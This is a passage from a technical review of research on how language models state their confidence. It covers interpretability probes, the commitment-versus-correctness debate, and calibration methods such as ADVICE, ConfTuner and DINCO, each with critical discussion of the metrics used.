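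*Attention blocking* stops one token from reading another. The researchers used it with a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Stopping the final colon from reading the question and answer changed the digit in about 10% of cases, no more than stopping it from reading an irrelevant token. Stopping the colon from reading the line break changed the digit in about 21% of cases. Stopping the line break from reading the answer changed it in about 20%, and this effect occurred in earlier layers.

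The results suggest that the line break collects information from the answer, and that the final colon reads it from there when the model is about to write its grade. But this isn't the only route. With the longer prompt, blocking every later token from reading the answer changed 70% of the grades, and 40% still changed when only the line break could read it. Kumaran and colleagues call the stored evaluation the dominant mechanism but not the sole one.

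They also say that the model computes its confidence automatically while it generates an answer. The experiments don't quite show this, because Gemma was reading its answer in a prompt. Reading an answer produces the same activations as writing it only if all the preceding text is the same. Here the text differed, because Gemma had originally answered after a prompt that began with the confidence instructions. Its grades on the two occasions had a correlation of .63. This limitation doesn't matter for supplied answers, since a model that rates a supplied answer is also reading it.

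### Before and after the answer

Steering, patching and noising the activations just before the answer had no detectable effect on stated confidence. These activations directly produce the answer's first token, so changing them should have changed stated confidence if it were a readout of the signal that determines the answer.

This is weaker evidence against the first-order account than it may seem. The prompt supplied the answer, so interfering before it couldn't change which answer the model rated. A model could also work out how surprising each answer token was on reaching it, without relying on the particular pattern the researchers added earlier.

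Gemma's stated confidence seems to depend on more than how hard the question is. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a linear probe, a regression that predicts stated confidence from the model's activations. The probe explained about 20% of the variance in stated confidence just before the answer, when the model had processed only the question, and about 75% at the line break after the answer. If stated confidence reflected only the question's difficulty, we would expect the probe to explain much more of it before the answer. Some signs of difficulty, such as an obscure name, may appear only with the answer, so difficulty could still account for part of the increase.

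### How much token probabilities explain

To test the first-order account more directly, Kumaran and colleagues predicted stated confidence from six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, including their average and their lowest value. The six summaries together explained 10% of the variance, and the activations at the line break explained a further 38%. The total of 48% is well below the 75% from the other probe, perhaps because the two regressions were tuned differently, in which case 38% is an underestimate.

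The average token log-probability, measured when Gemma first answered, explained only 4.9% of the variance in the grades Gemma gave on that occasion and 8.4% in the grades it gave later. Token confidence depends heavily on the surrounding prompt, but a mismatch between prompts doesn't explain the weak relationship, because the relationship was even weaker for grades given on the same occasion.

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that stated confidence reflects a richer evaluation of how well the question and answer fit. But Gemma's grades were no better than average log-probability at ranking right answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of .71 compared with .75. A plausible wrong answer also fits its question, as John Adams does for a question about who the third president was.

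The swaps show that the grade follows the stored evaluation even when the answer in the text stays the same, so a supplied answer should receive whatever evaluation the model forms when it reaches the end of that answer. But the swaps have a similar limitation, because they don't show what the evaluation measures. A high-grade prompt is likely to have an easier question and a more familiar answer than a low-grade one, and its answer is more likely to be correct. A swap may transfer all these differences at once. Swapping between the reference answer and a plausible wrong answer to the same question would at least keep the question constant.

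Only part of the account has support from more than one model:

| Result at the line break, unless stated | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen2.5 7B | Magistral Small 24B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering changes confidence | Yes | Yes, but less | – |
| Patching restores confidence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Noising disrupts confidence | Yes | Yes | No |
| Swapping transfers confidence | Yes | Yes | Yes, mostly upwards |
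| Attention blocking reveals the route | Yes | – | – |
| Interfering just before the answer has no effect | Yes | – | – |
| Activations explain more than token probabilities | Yes | – | – |

A dash means Kumaran and colleagues report no such test. Magistral is a reasoning model, and information about its confidence was spread along its written reasoning, especially towards the end. That may be why erasing the line break alone made no difference. Magistral also graded about 92% of its answers "Almost certain", which left little room for a swap to raise confidence in most of them.

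### Commitment or correctness?

The stored evaluation may measure willingness to stand by the answer more than it measures correctness. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested this with a task modelled on experiments in which a rat makes a choice and then decides how long to wait for a reward.

The model first answers a question. In a separate prompt, it states its confidence in that answer. Later, it sees the question and answer again and chooses either to commit, which shows the answer to a fictitious user, or to abstain and reply "I don't know." The first two prompts don't mention this decision.

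Four models took part without reasoning first: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B. They answered short factual questions from SimpleQA with four options each, and harder questions from MMLU-Pro with ten. Kumaran then calculated two AUROCs for each confidence score, one for telling right answers from wrong ones and one for telling commitments from abstentions. The difference is the decision–truth gap:

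gap = AUROC(abstention) − AUROC(correctness)

Stated confidence, given as one of ten verbal grades, predicted what the model would do better than it predicted whether the model was right. The gap was positive in all eight combinations of model and benchmark, with a median of .13. Token confidence, calculated from the probabilities of the option labels and rescaled, predicted both about equally well, with a median gap of .018.

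Kumaran next used a regression to remove the part of each score that the other could predict, then tested what remained. The table shows medians over the eight combinations, and those for the unadjusted scores were calculated from the published results.

| Score | AUROC for correctness | AUROC for abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Stated grade | .60 | .74 |
| Stated grade, token confidence removed | .49 | .64 |
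| Token confidence | .72 | .72 |
| Token confidence, stated grade removed | .69 | .63 |

Without the part it shared with token confidence, the stated grade distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones no better than chance, but it still predicted abstention to varying degrees. On SimpleQA, its AUROC for abstention was .77 for Gemma 4 but only .54 for GPT-4o.

The standard prompt for the decision told the model that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Removing this warning cut GPT-4o's abstentions on SimpleQA from 72% to 35%, but the gap for stated grades remained larger than the gap for token confidence in all eight combinations.

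The result also extended to four reasoning models: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen3 235B with reasoning switched on. Kumaran also tested them on two further benchmarks of expert questions, one with free-form answers. The gap was positive in 15 of 16 model-benchmark combinations, with a median of .16. The separation from token confidence is less certain here, because token probabilities were available in only seven combinations and are a poor measure of a reasoning model's uncertainty.

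Kumaran trained probes on the two Gemma models' activations just after the answer, before the models had read the request to commit or abstain. The probes predicted the later decision with an AUROC of .94 in Gemma 4 and .95 in Gemma 3, compared with .66 and .64 for correctness. In Gemma 4 only, Kumaran also pushed activations towards low stated confidence, along a direction that excluded the pattern for token confidence, which made the model abstain more often.

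Some of the difference between the probes is expected. The decision is the model's own output, which the prompt completely determines under greedy decoding, whereas correctness depends on facts the model may not have.

### Is the remainder commitment?

Kumaran compares two explanations in which the model abstains when its confidence falls below some threshold. In the first, confidence consists of evidence about correctness plus noise, and the second adds a separate readiness to commit. Kumaran argues that only the second predicts the result, because noise should predict neither correctness nor abstention.

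Noise in a model's confidence can predict abstention without predicting correctness if it enters before the abstention threshold. Suppose confidence is c = z + e, where z is evidence and e is noise unrelated to correctness, and the model abstains when c is below t. Removing z leaves e, which still predicts abstention because a low e makes c more likely to fall below t. If z and e are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, and the model abstains half the time, then e has an AUROC of 5/6 (about .83) for abstention and .50 for correctness. The noise would fail to predict abstention only if it affected the confidence report but not the decision to abstain.

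The model stated its confidence and made its decision in response to separate prompts, so "noise" here means anything that influenced both replies without indicating correctness. A familiar name or a mistaken belief could do that. Kumaran's data show that stated confidence contains such noise. One interpretation is that it reflects commitment, but plausibility would also fit the data.

In several combinations, what remained of the stated grade after the regression had an AUROC for correctness below .5, which Kumaran takes as further evidence against the simpler explanation. But the regression itself can produce values below .5. If stated and token confidence share something unrelated to correctness, such as familiarity, the regression may subtract too much of the evidence about correctness along with it.

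It is hard to say what commitment to a supplied answer would mean. Kumaran's prompts present the answer as "Your previous answer", and the model had in fact chosen it. An experimenter could ask a model whether to show a user someone else's answer, but then the model would be endorsing an answer rather than standing by its own. If commitment to its own choice were the main influence on stated confidence, a model should be much more confident in its own wrong answer than in the reference answer it passed over. Kim and Kang found almost no such difference, which suggests that, at least in their smaller models, any readiness to commit extends to answers the model didn't choose.

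Like the standard tests, Kumaran's AUROCs compare answers to different questions. Question difficulty doesn't seem to explain the main result, at least on SimpleQA. Adjusting for how often GPT-4o answered each question correctly over 20 attempts hardly changed how well the remainder of the stated grade predicted abstention. But the study can't show how a model would rate two competing answers to the same question.

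### Confidence and later actions

A model's readiness to commit to an answer should also affect its other decisions. Pal and colleagues found only a loose link between a model's confidence and whether it kept its answer when a user challenged it. They also tested bets and the use of a search tool. They used seven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B.

For the bets, the models gave probabilities for future events from the forecasting site Metaculus. They then saw the market's odds and had to bet in line with their beliefs. A model that gives an event 70% when the market gives it 50% should bet that it will happen. No model bet on the side favoured by its own probability in more than 79% of cases, and the GPT models often bet on the other side in a majority of cases. All the models except Gemma 2 9B had bet on the right side in a practice round with a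 fair coin, so most of them could do the task. Seeing the odds may have changed their beliefs, but moving part of the way towards the market's estimate would justify only a smaller bet on the same side.

In the search experiment, the models answered trivia questions and rated their confidence. In a separate conversation, they got each question again, with a search tool to use if they were unsure. They generally searched somewhat more when their confidence had been low, but Mistral Small's stated confidence had almost no relationship to whether it searched.

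Good calibration didn't guarantee consistent behaviour either. Across the bets, searches and user challenges, how well calibrated a model was correlated only .17 on average with how consistently it acted. Stated confidence was much better calibrated than P(True), with an expected calibration error of .127 against .428, but its average consistency score was lower, at .361 against .472. The consistency scores aren't fully comparable, because Pal and colleagues didn't use stated confidence in the user-challenge experiment.

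These results probably differ from Kumaran's because the tasks differ. Kumaran's model sees the same question and answer a second time and judges whether the answer is good enough to show, which is nearly the same task as stating its confidence. In the search experiment, the model gets the question without its earlier answer, and in the betting experiment it has to combine its belief with the odds. Stated confidence seems to predict a later decision well when that decision is another judgement of the same text, and much less well when the model has to use the judgement for something else.

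## Methods that make confidence depend on the answer

If stated confidence tracks correctness poorly because it barely depends on the answer, then making it depend on the answer should help. Researchers have tried this by training models, having them rate competing answers, and letting them reason before they give a number. Most of these methods improve ECE, AUROC or both, but neither score measures whether a model has become better at telling right from wrong answers to the same question.

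### Training on pairs of answers

Seo and colleagues found that a model's stated confidence depended only weakly on its answer, and they designed a training method, ADVICE, to strengthen that dependence. They took 4,000 questions from TriviaQA and kept those that the model answered correctly with greedy decoding. They paired each right answer with a wrong one, sampled at random from the same model's replies. This gave about 1,000 training examples for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and about 2,000 for Mistral-7B.

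Training minimises the sum of four terms. In the table, P⁺ and P⁻ are the model's probability distributions over the grades for the right and the wrong answer, and μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average confidences. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which can't exceed .693.

| Term | Formula | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Language modelling | average of −ln p over the tokens of the right answer | Losing the ability to answer questions |
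| Divergence | max(0, .6 − JSD(P⁺, P⁻)) | Grading both answers alike |
| Margin | max(0, 1 − (μ⁺ − μ⁻)) | Grading the wrong answer higher |
| Sum | absolute value of 1 − (μ⁺ + μ⁻) | Rating both answers high, or both low |

A model that always gave 0.1 confidence to the right answer and 0.9 to the wrong one would satisfy the divergence and sum terms perfectly, and only the margin term would penalise it.

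Pairing right and wrong answers in training matters as much as the formulas. Each question comes with one of each, so the question's difficulty can't help distinguish them, and the model has to use the answer itself.

A model could still do well in training by reporting how strongly it favours an answer. The right answer in each pair is the one the model would give anyway, and the wrong answer is one it gives only some of the time, so these pairs can't distinguish favouring an answer from knowing whether it is right.

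### Training on single answers

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, trained models without pairs. The model answers a question and states its confidence, and training minimises a version of the Brier score:

loss = Σ_i q_i × (y − i/N)²

where q_i is the probability that the model gives to grade i on a scale from 0 to N, and y is 1 if its answer was correct and 0 if not. Li and colleagues prove that the best strategy is to put all the probability on the grade closest to the true chance of being correct. The method needs only about 2,000 questions.

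In the proof, the chance of being correct is the model's chance of answering the given question correctly. A model whose stated confidence reflects only the question's difficulty can therefore reach the target, which is impossible with ADVICE's pairs.

One of Li and colleagues' own tests suggests that difficulty accounts for much of the improvement. Averaged over five datasets, training raised Llama-3.1-8B's AUROC from .592 to .674. When they had the trained model state its confidence before giving its answer, AUROC was still .643, about three fifths of the way up. (The model may already have been working out its answer at that point, so not all of this has to be difficulty.)

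### Which kind of training works better?

Seo and colleagues compared the two methods. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B:

| Dataset | ECE, untrained | ECE, ADVICE | ECE, ConfTuner | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, ADVICE | AUROC, ConfTuner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | .219 | .062 | .057 | .527 | .774 | .827 |
| MMLU | .210 | .056 | .110 | .501 | .659 | .757 |
| LogiQA | .391 | .119 | .184 | .509 | .578 | .714 |

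ADVICE made a large difference, even on MMLU and LogiQA, which weren't in its training data. The trained model had higher AUROCs, meaning that its confidence better separated correct answers from incorrect ones. On LogiQA, however, the AUROC gain was small, and most of the improvement was in the level of confidence.

ConfTuner had a higher AUROC than ADVICE on all three datasets for Gemma and Mistral, while ADVICE had the higher AUROC on all three for Llama. Seo and colleagues write that ADVICE did better in 19 of 24 comparisons on MMLU and LogiQA, but their table shows 16, and only two of those are comparisons of AUROC.

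The comparison doesn't show that pairs are unnecessary. For Llama, Seo and colleagues used the ConfTuner model that Li and colleagues had published. For Gemma and Mistral, they trained ConfTuner on their own data, which contains only questions that the model answers correctly with greedy decoding. If ConfTuner had seen only the right answers, it would have learned to state maximum confidence every time, so it probably saw the wrong answers too. ConfTuner did best on Gemma and Mistral, the two models that probably learned from pairs, so the data may matter more than ADVICE's loss. The scales also differ, since ConfTuner used digits while the ADVICE figures average over digits and letters.

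Part of ADVICE's effect is just a change in average confidence. The sum term pulls the average towards .5, which is right for pairs with one correct answer but too low for a model that is usually correct. When Seo and colleagues trained Llama with only the language-modelling and sum terms, its ECE on TriviaQA was .325, against .133 with language modelling alone. Llama gets about three quarters of these questions right and confidence can't exceed 1, so overconfidence alone could produce an ECE of at most about .25, and some of the error must be underconfidence. On SciQ, where the models answer over 90% of the questions correctly, the untrained model had the best calibration.

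For Gemma, the divergence term produced most of the reduction in ECE. On TriviaQA, ECE was .230 with language modelling alone, .086 with the divergence term added, .168 with the margin term added instead, and .062 with all four terms. Seo and colleagues don't give AUROCs for these variants, so it isn't clear which terms improved the ranking.

The ADVICE paper also repeats its test of replacing the answer with padding. After ADVICE training, the models gave the padding mostly low grades instead of high ones. Because only the answer changes and the question stays the same, this is the most direct evidence that training made confidence depend on the answer. But rejecting an empty answer is much easier than rejecting a plausible wrong one. The main tests compare answers to different questions and don't measure the margin between a right and a wrong answer to the same test question, although the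 training targets that margin.

ADVICE has no test on other models' answers, because its pairs and test answers all come from the model itself. For ConfTuner, Li and colleagues trained Llama to rate GPT-4o's answers. Over five datasets, Llama's confidence had an average AUROC of .63, compared with .59 for GPT-4o's confidence in its own answers. ECE fell from .164 to .097. About three quarters of the gain in AUROC came from StrategyQA. Llama rated only one answer per question, so it may just have learned which questions GPT-4o tends to get wrong.

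### Dividing by the confidence in competing answers

Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, proposed DINCO, a method that works without training. They suspected that models are suggestible, accepting a claim partly because someone has presented it, especially when they have little information about the subject. For example, a model with no information about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and also 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990.

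To test this, they had Qwen3-8B answer 1,000 TriviaQA questions and produce competing answers to each. The model rated every answer separately with P(True), and they added up the ratings for each question. If the model gave low ratings when it lacked the relevant knowledge, the total should be near 1 for questions it got right and near 0 for those it got wrong. If its errors came from high confidence in a single wrong answer, the totals should be similar for both groups. Only suggestibility, they argued, would make the total higher for the questions it got wrong.

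The total was higher on those questions, in both mean and median, although the model gave many wrong answers a confidence near 0. This result is consistent with suggestibility, but equally consistent with a model that gives high confidence by default and lowers it only when it knows something against the answer. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because an experimenter can't have a model rate a claim without presenting it.

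In either case, a high number means little if competing answers get high numbers too. DINCO therefore divides the confidence in the main answer, c₀, by the total:

c′ = c₀ / max(1, c₀ + Σ_j w_j × c_j)

where c_j is the confidence in the j-th competing answer and w_j is its weight. A small separate model sets the weights, which are low for a competing answer that repeats another one or doesn't contradict the main answer. The 1 in the formula keeps confidence from rising when the total is below 1.

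Suppose a model rates three answers to each of two questions. The three exclude one another, so every weight is 1.

| Question | Answer | Stated confidence | After division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third US president | Thomas Jefferson | .90 | .38 |
| | John Adams | .80 | .33 |
| | Andrew Jackson | .70 | .29 |
| Capital of France | Paris | .90 | .90 |
| | Lyon | .05 | .05 |
| | Marseille | .05 | .05 |

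The totals are 2.4 for Jefferson's question and 1 for Paris's. Both answers started with the same confidence, but dividing by the totals lowers Jefferson's and leaves Paris's unchanged. This is because the model gives Jefferson's rivals almost as much confidence as Jefferson, while it clearly favours Paris.

Dividing the model's ratings of all three answers to a question by the same number doesn't change their order. If the model had rated Adams above Jefferson, Adams would still be ahead. The division also shrinks the margin between Jefferson and Adams, from .10 to .04. In Kim and Kang's test, the average confidence was .821 for the reference answer and .761 for the plausible wrong answer. Applying the division to these averages would give about .52 and .48. These numbers are much more sensible, but a user choosing between the two answers would still choose the same one.

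So the division uses differences between answers to one question to improve comparisons across questions. The full method also samples five answers and averages c′ with the share of them that agree with the main answer. That share can change the ranking of answers to the same question.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested DINCO on four small open models with TriviaQA, and on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with SimpleQA. The averages in the table come from their published results.

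| Method | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, SimpleQA | AUROC, SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | .28 | .77 | .48 | .63 |
| Agreement among sampled answers | .21 | .77 | .20 | .75 |
| P(True) after division | .16 | .82 | .13 | .70 |
| Full DINCO | .11 | .85 | .09 | .77 |

AUROC improved along with ECE, so the division doesn't just lower confidence overall. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, even agreement among 100 sampled answers did worse than DINCO with five samples and five competing answers.

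The weights are essential. Without them, division raised Qwen3-8B's ECE from .240 to .358 and lowered its AUROC from .817 to .778. If "Jefferson" and "Thomas Jefferson" count as competitors, a correct answer loses half its confidence even though both name the same person.

One example from Qwen3-8B shows how bad the original ratings can be. Asked what a character in the film *The Living Daylights* kept in her cello case, the model gave "A gun" a confidence of 1.00, but it also gave 1.00 to a bomb, .92 to a set of keys and .82 to a jar of spiders. Its ratings for all the answers totaled 5.91, and dividing by that total lowered its confidence in the gun to .17. The benchmark's answer is "A machine gun", so it is debatable whether .17 was an improvement.

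These results are for P(True). In a version for models that don't reveal their probabilities, Wang and Stengel-Eskin used stated percentages and had the model list the competing answers itself. AUROC on SimpleQA was .61 for GPT-4.1 and .70 for Gemini, compared with .79 and .76 in the main version. They report that stated percentages also benefit from division, but these figures suggest that the percentages are less informative to begin with.

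Tian and colleagues took a simpler approach, asking for several answers and their probabilities in one reply. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) also has a model state a probability distribution over answers. Wang and Stengel-Eskin object that a model can make such numbers add up to 1 by simple arithmetic, which hides the inconsistency that DINCO relies on. In their tests, asking for ten guesses in one reply gave an average AUROC of only .67 on TriviaQA.

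The DINCO paper doesn't test the method on other models' answers either. The formula allows this, since the main answer could come from any source, and the prompts already present it in the user's turn as a candidate answer. But the competing answers would still come from the model doing the rating, and another model's wrong answer might be one that the rating model would never have generated.

### Reasoning before stating a number

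A model can also consider competing answers in its reasoning. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) varied how much the open reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-32B wrote before giving an answer and a confidence percentage. They cut the reasoning off when it reached a set length, and added the word "Wait" when the model tried to stop early. For comparison, they used semantic entropy, which is higher when ten sampled answers differ more in meaning. The test had 270 questions.

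| Method | Accuracy, factual questions | AUROC, factual questions | Accuracy, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no reasoning | .51 | .66 | .27 | .59 |
| Stated confidence, about 220 tokens | .53 | .84 | .56 | .73 |
| Semantic entropy, similar number of tokens | .47 | .89 | .25 | .86 |

The factual questions are more informative because reasoning hardly changed how many the model got right, yet it made the model much more reliable at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Across all questions, with 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, average confidence in wrong answers fell to about 80%, while confidence in correct answers stayed near 95%.

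Podolak and Verma then checked whether another model could estimate DeepSeek's uncertainty from its reasoning text alone. They gave the text to GPT-4o-mini, which listed the possible answers and predicted which one DeepSeek would give. They counted a prediction spread over several answers as high uncertainty. With about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, this measure identified DeepSeek's wrong answers with an AUROC of .841, compared with .851 for DeepSeek's own stated confidence.

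GPT-4o-mini was guessing what DeepSeek would say, not judging whether the answer was correct. Its list of options may also have revealed whether DeepSeek was right, because the instructions were to include both DeepSeek's final answer and the correct answer. These were one option when DeepSeek was right and two when it was wrong. Extra options tend to raise the measured uncertainty, so part of the .841 could come from how the list was built.

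The DeepSeek results show that the model's stated confidence contains little information about correctness until it has reasoned. Podolak and Verma go further and conclude that the model has no hidden sense of its uncertainty and has to write out the alternatives first. That conclusion is too strong, because Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma evaluates an answer before anyone asks it to, without any written reasoning.

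Mei and colleagues found that larger reasoning budgets increased confidence in wrong answers, which seems to contradict the DeepSeek result. However, they compared low, medium and high amounts of reasoning, while the biggest gain in the DeepSeek experiment came from having some reasoning instead of none. Podolak and Verma also instructed the model to keep re-evaluating its confidence as it reasoned. A model that uses its extra tokens to argue for one answer may well become more certain of it.

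Mei and colleagues also tested something close to reasoning about a supplied answer. In a second stage, they gave the model its earlier reasoning and answer and had it assess them without changing the answer. One prompt was neutral. Two others told the model to look for flaws, and one of these also showed it its earlier confidence. In one example, a model had answered "1961" with 75% confidence, but the correct year was 1969. Its confidence fell to 20% after it criticised its reasoning as guesswork.

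A prompt that tells a model to find flaws in an answer will probably lower its confidence in right answers too. Mei and colleagues measured calibration error but didn't report AUROC, so we can't tell from their results whether the criticism lowered confidence more for wrong answers than for right ones. The models were also judging their own answers rather than supplied ones.

*How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) describes a prompt that similarly shows a model its own finished reasoning and answer in a new turn, where the model must choose one of ten grades. An experimenter could substitute another model's answer.

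Other recent work trains models to state confidence after reasoning. *When Words Fall Short* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers and adds a Brier-style term for the stated confidence. As with ConfTuner, this reward doesn't by itself stop the model from basing its confidence on how hard the question is. *CALIBER* (2026) asks for confidence both before and after reasoning. The first number should estimate how likely the model is to solve the question, and the second how likely this particular answer is to be right, so each needs its own training target.

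No study yet seems to have let a model reason about a right and a wrong answer to the same question and compared its stated confidence in them. Such a test might not turn out as well as the DeepSeek results suggest. The obvious way to check a supplied answer is to solve the question and compare the answers. On questions the model can solve, this should widen the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers. On questions it gets wrong, this could lower its confidence in the correct answer, and if the supplied wrong answer came from another model that made the same mistake, that answer would get the higher confidence.
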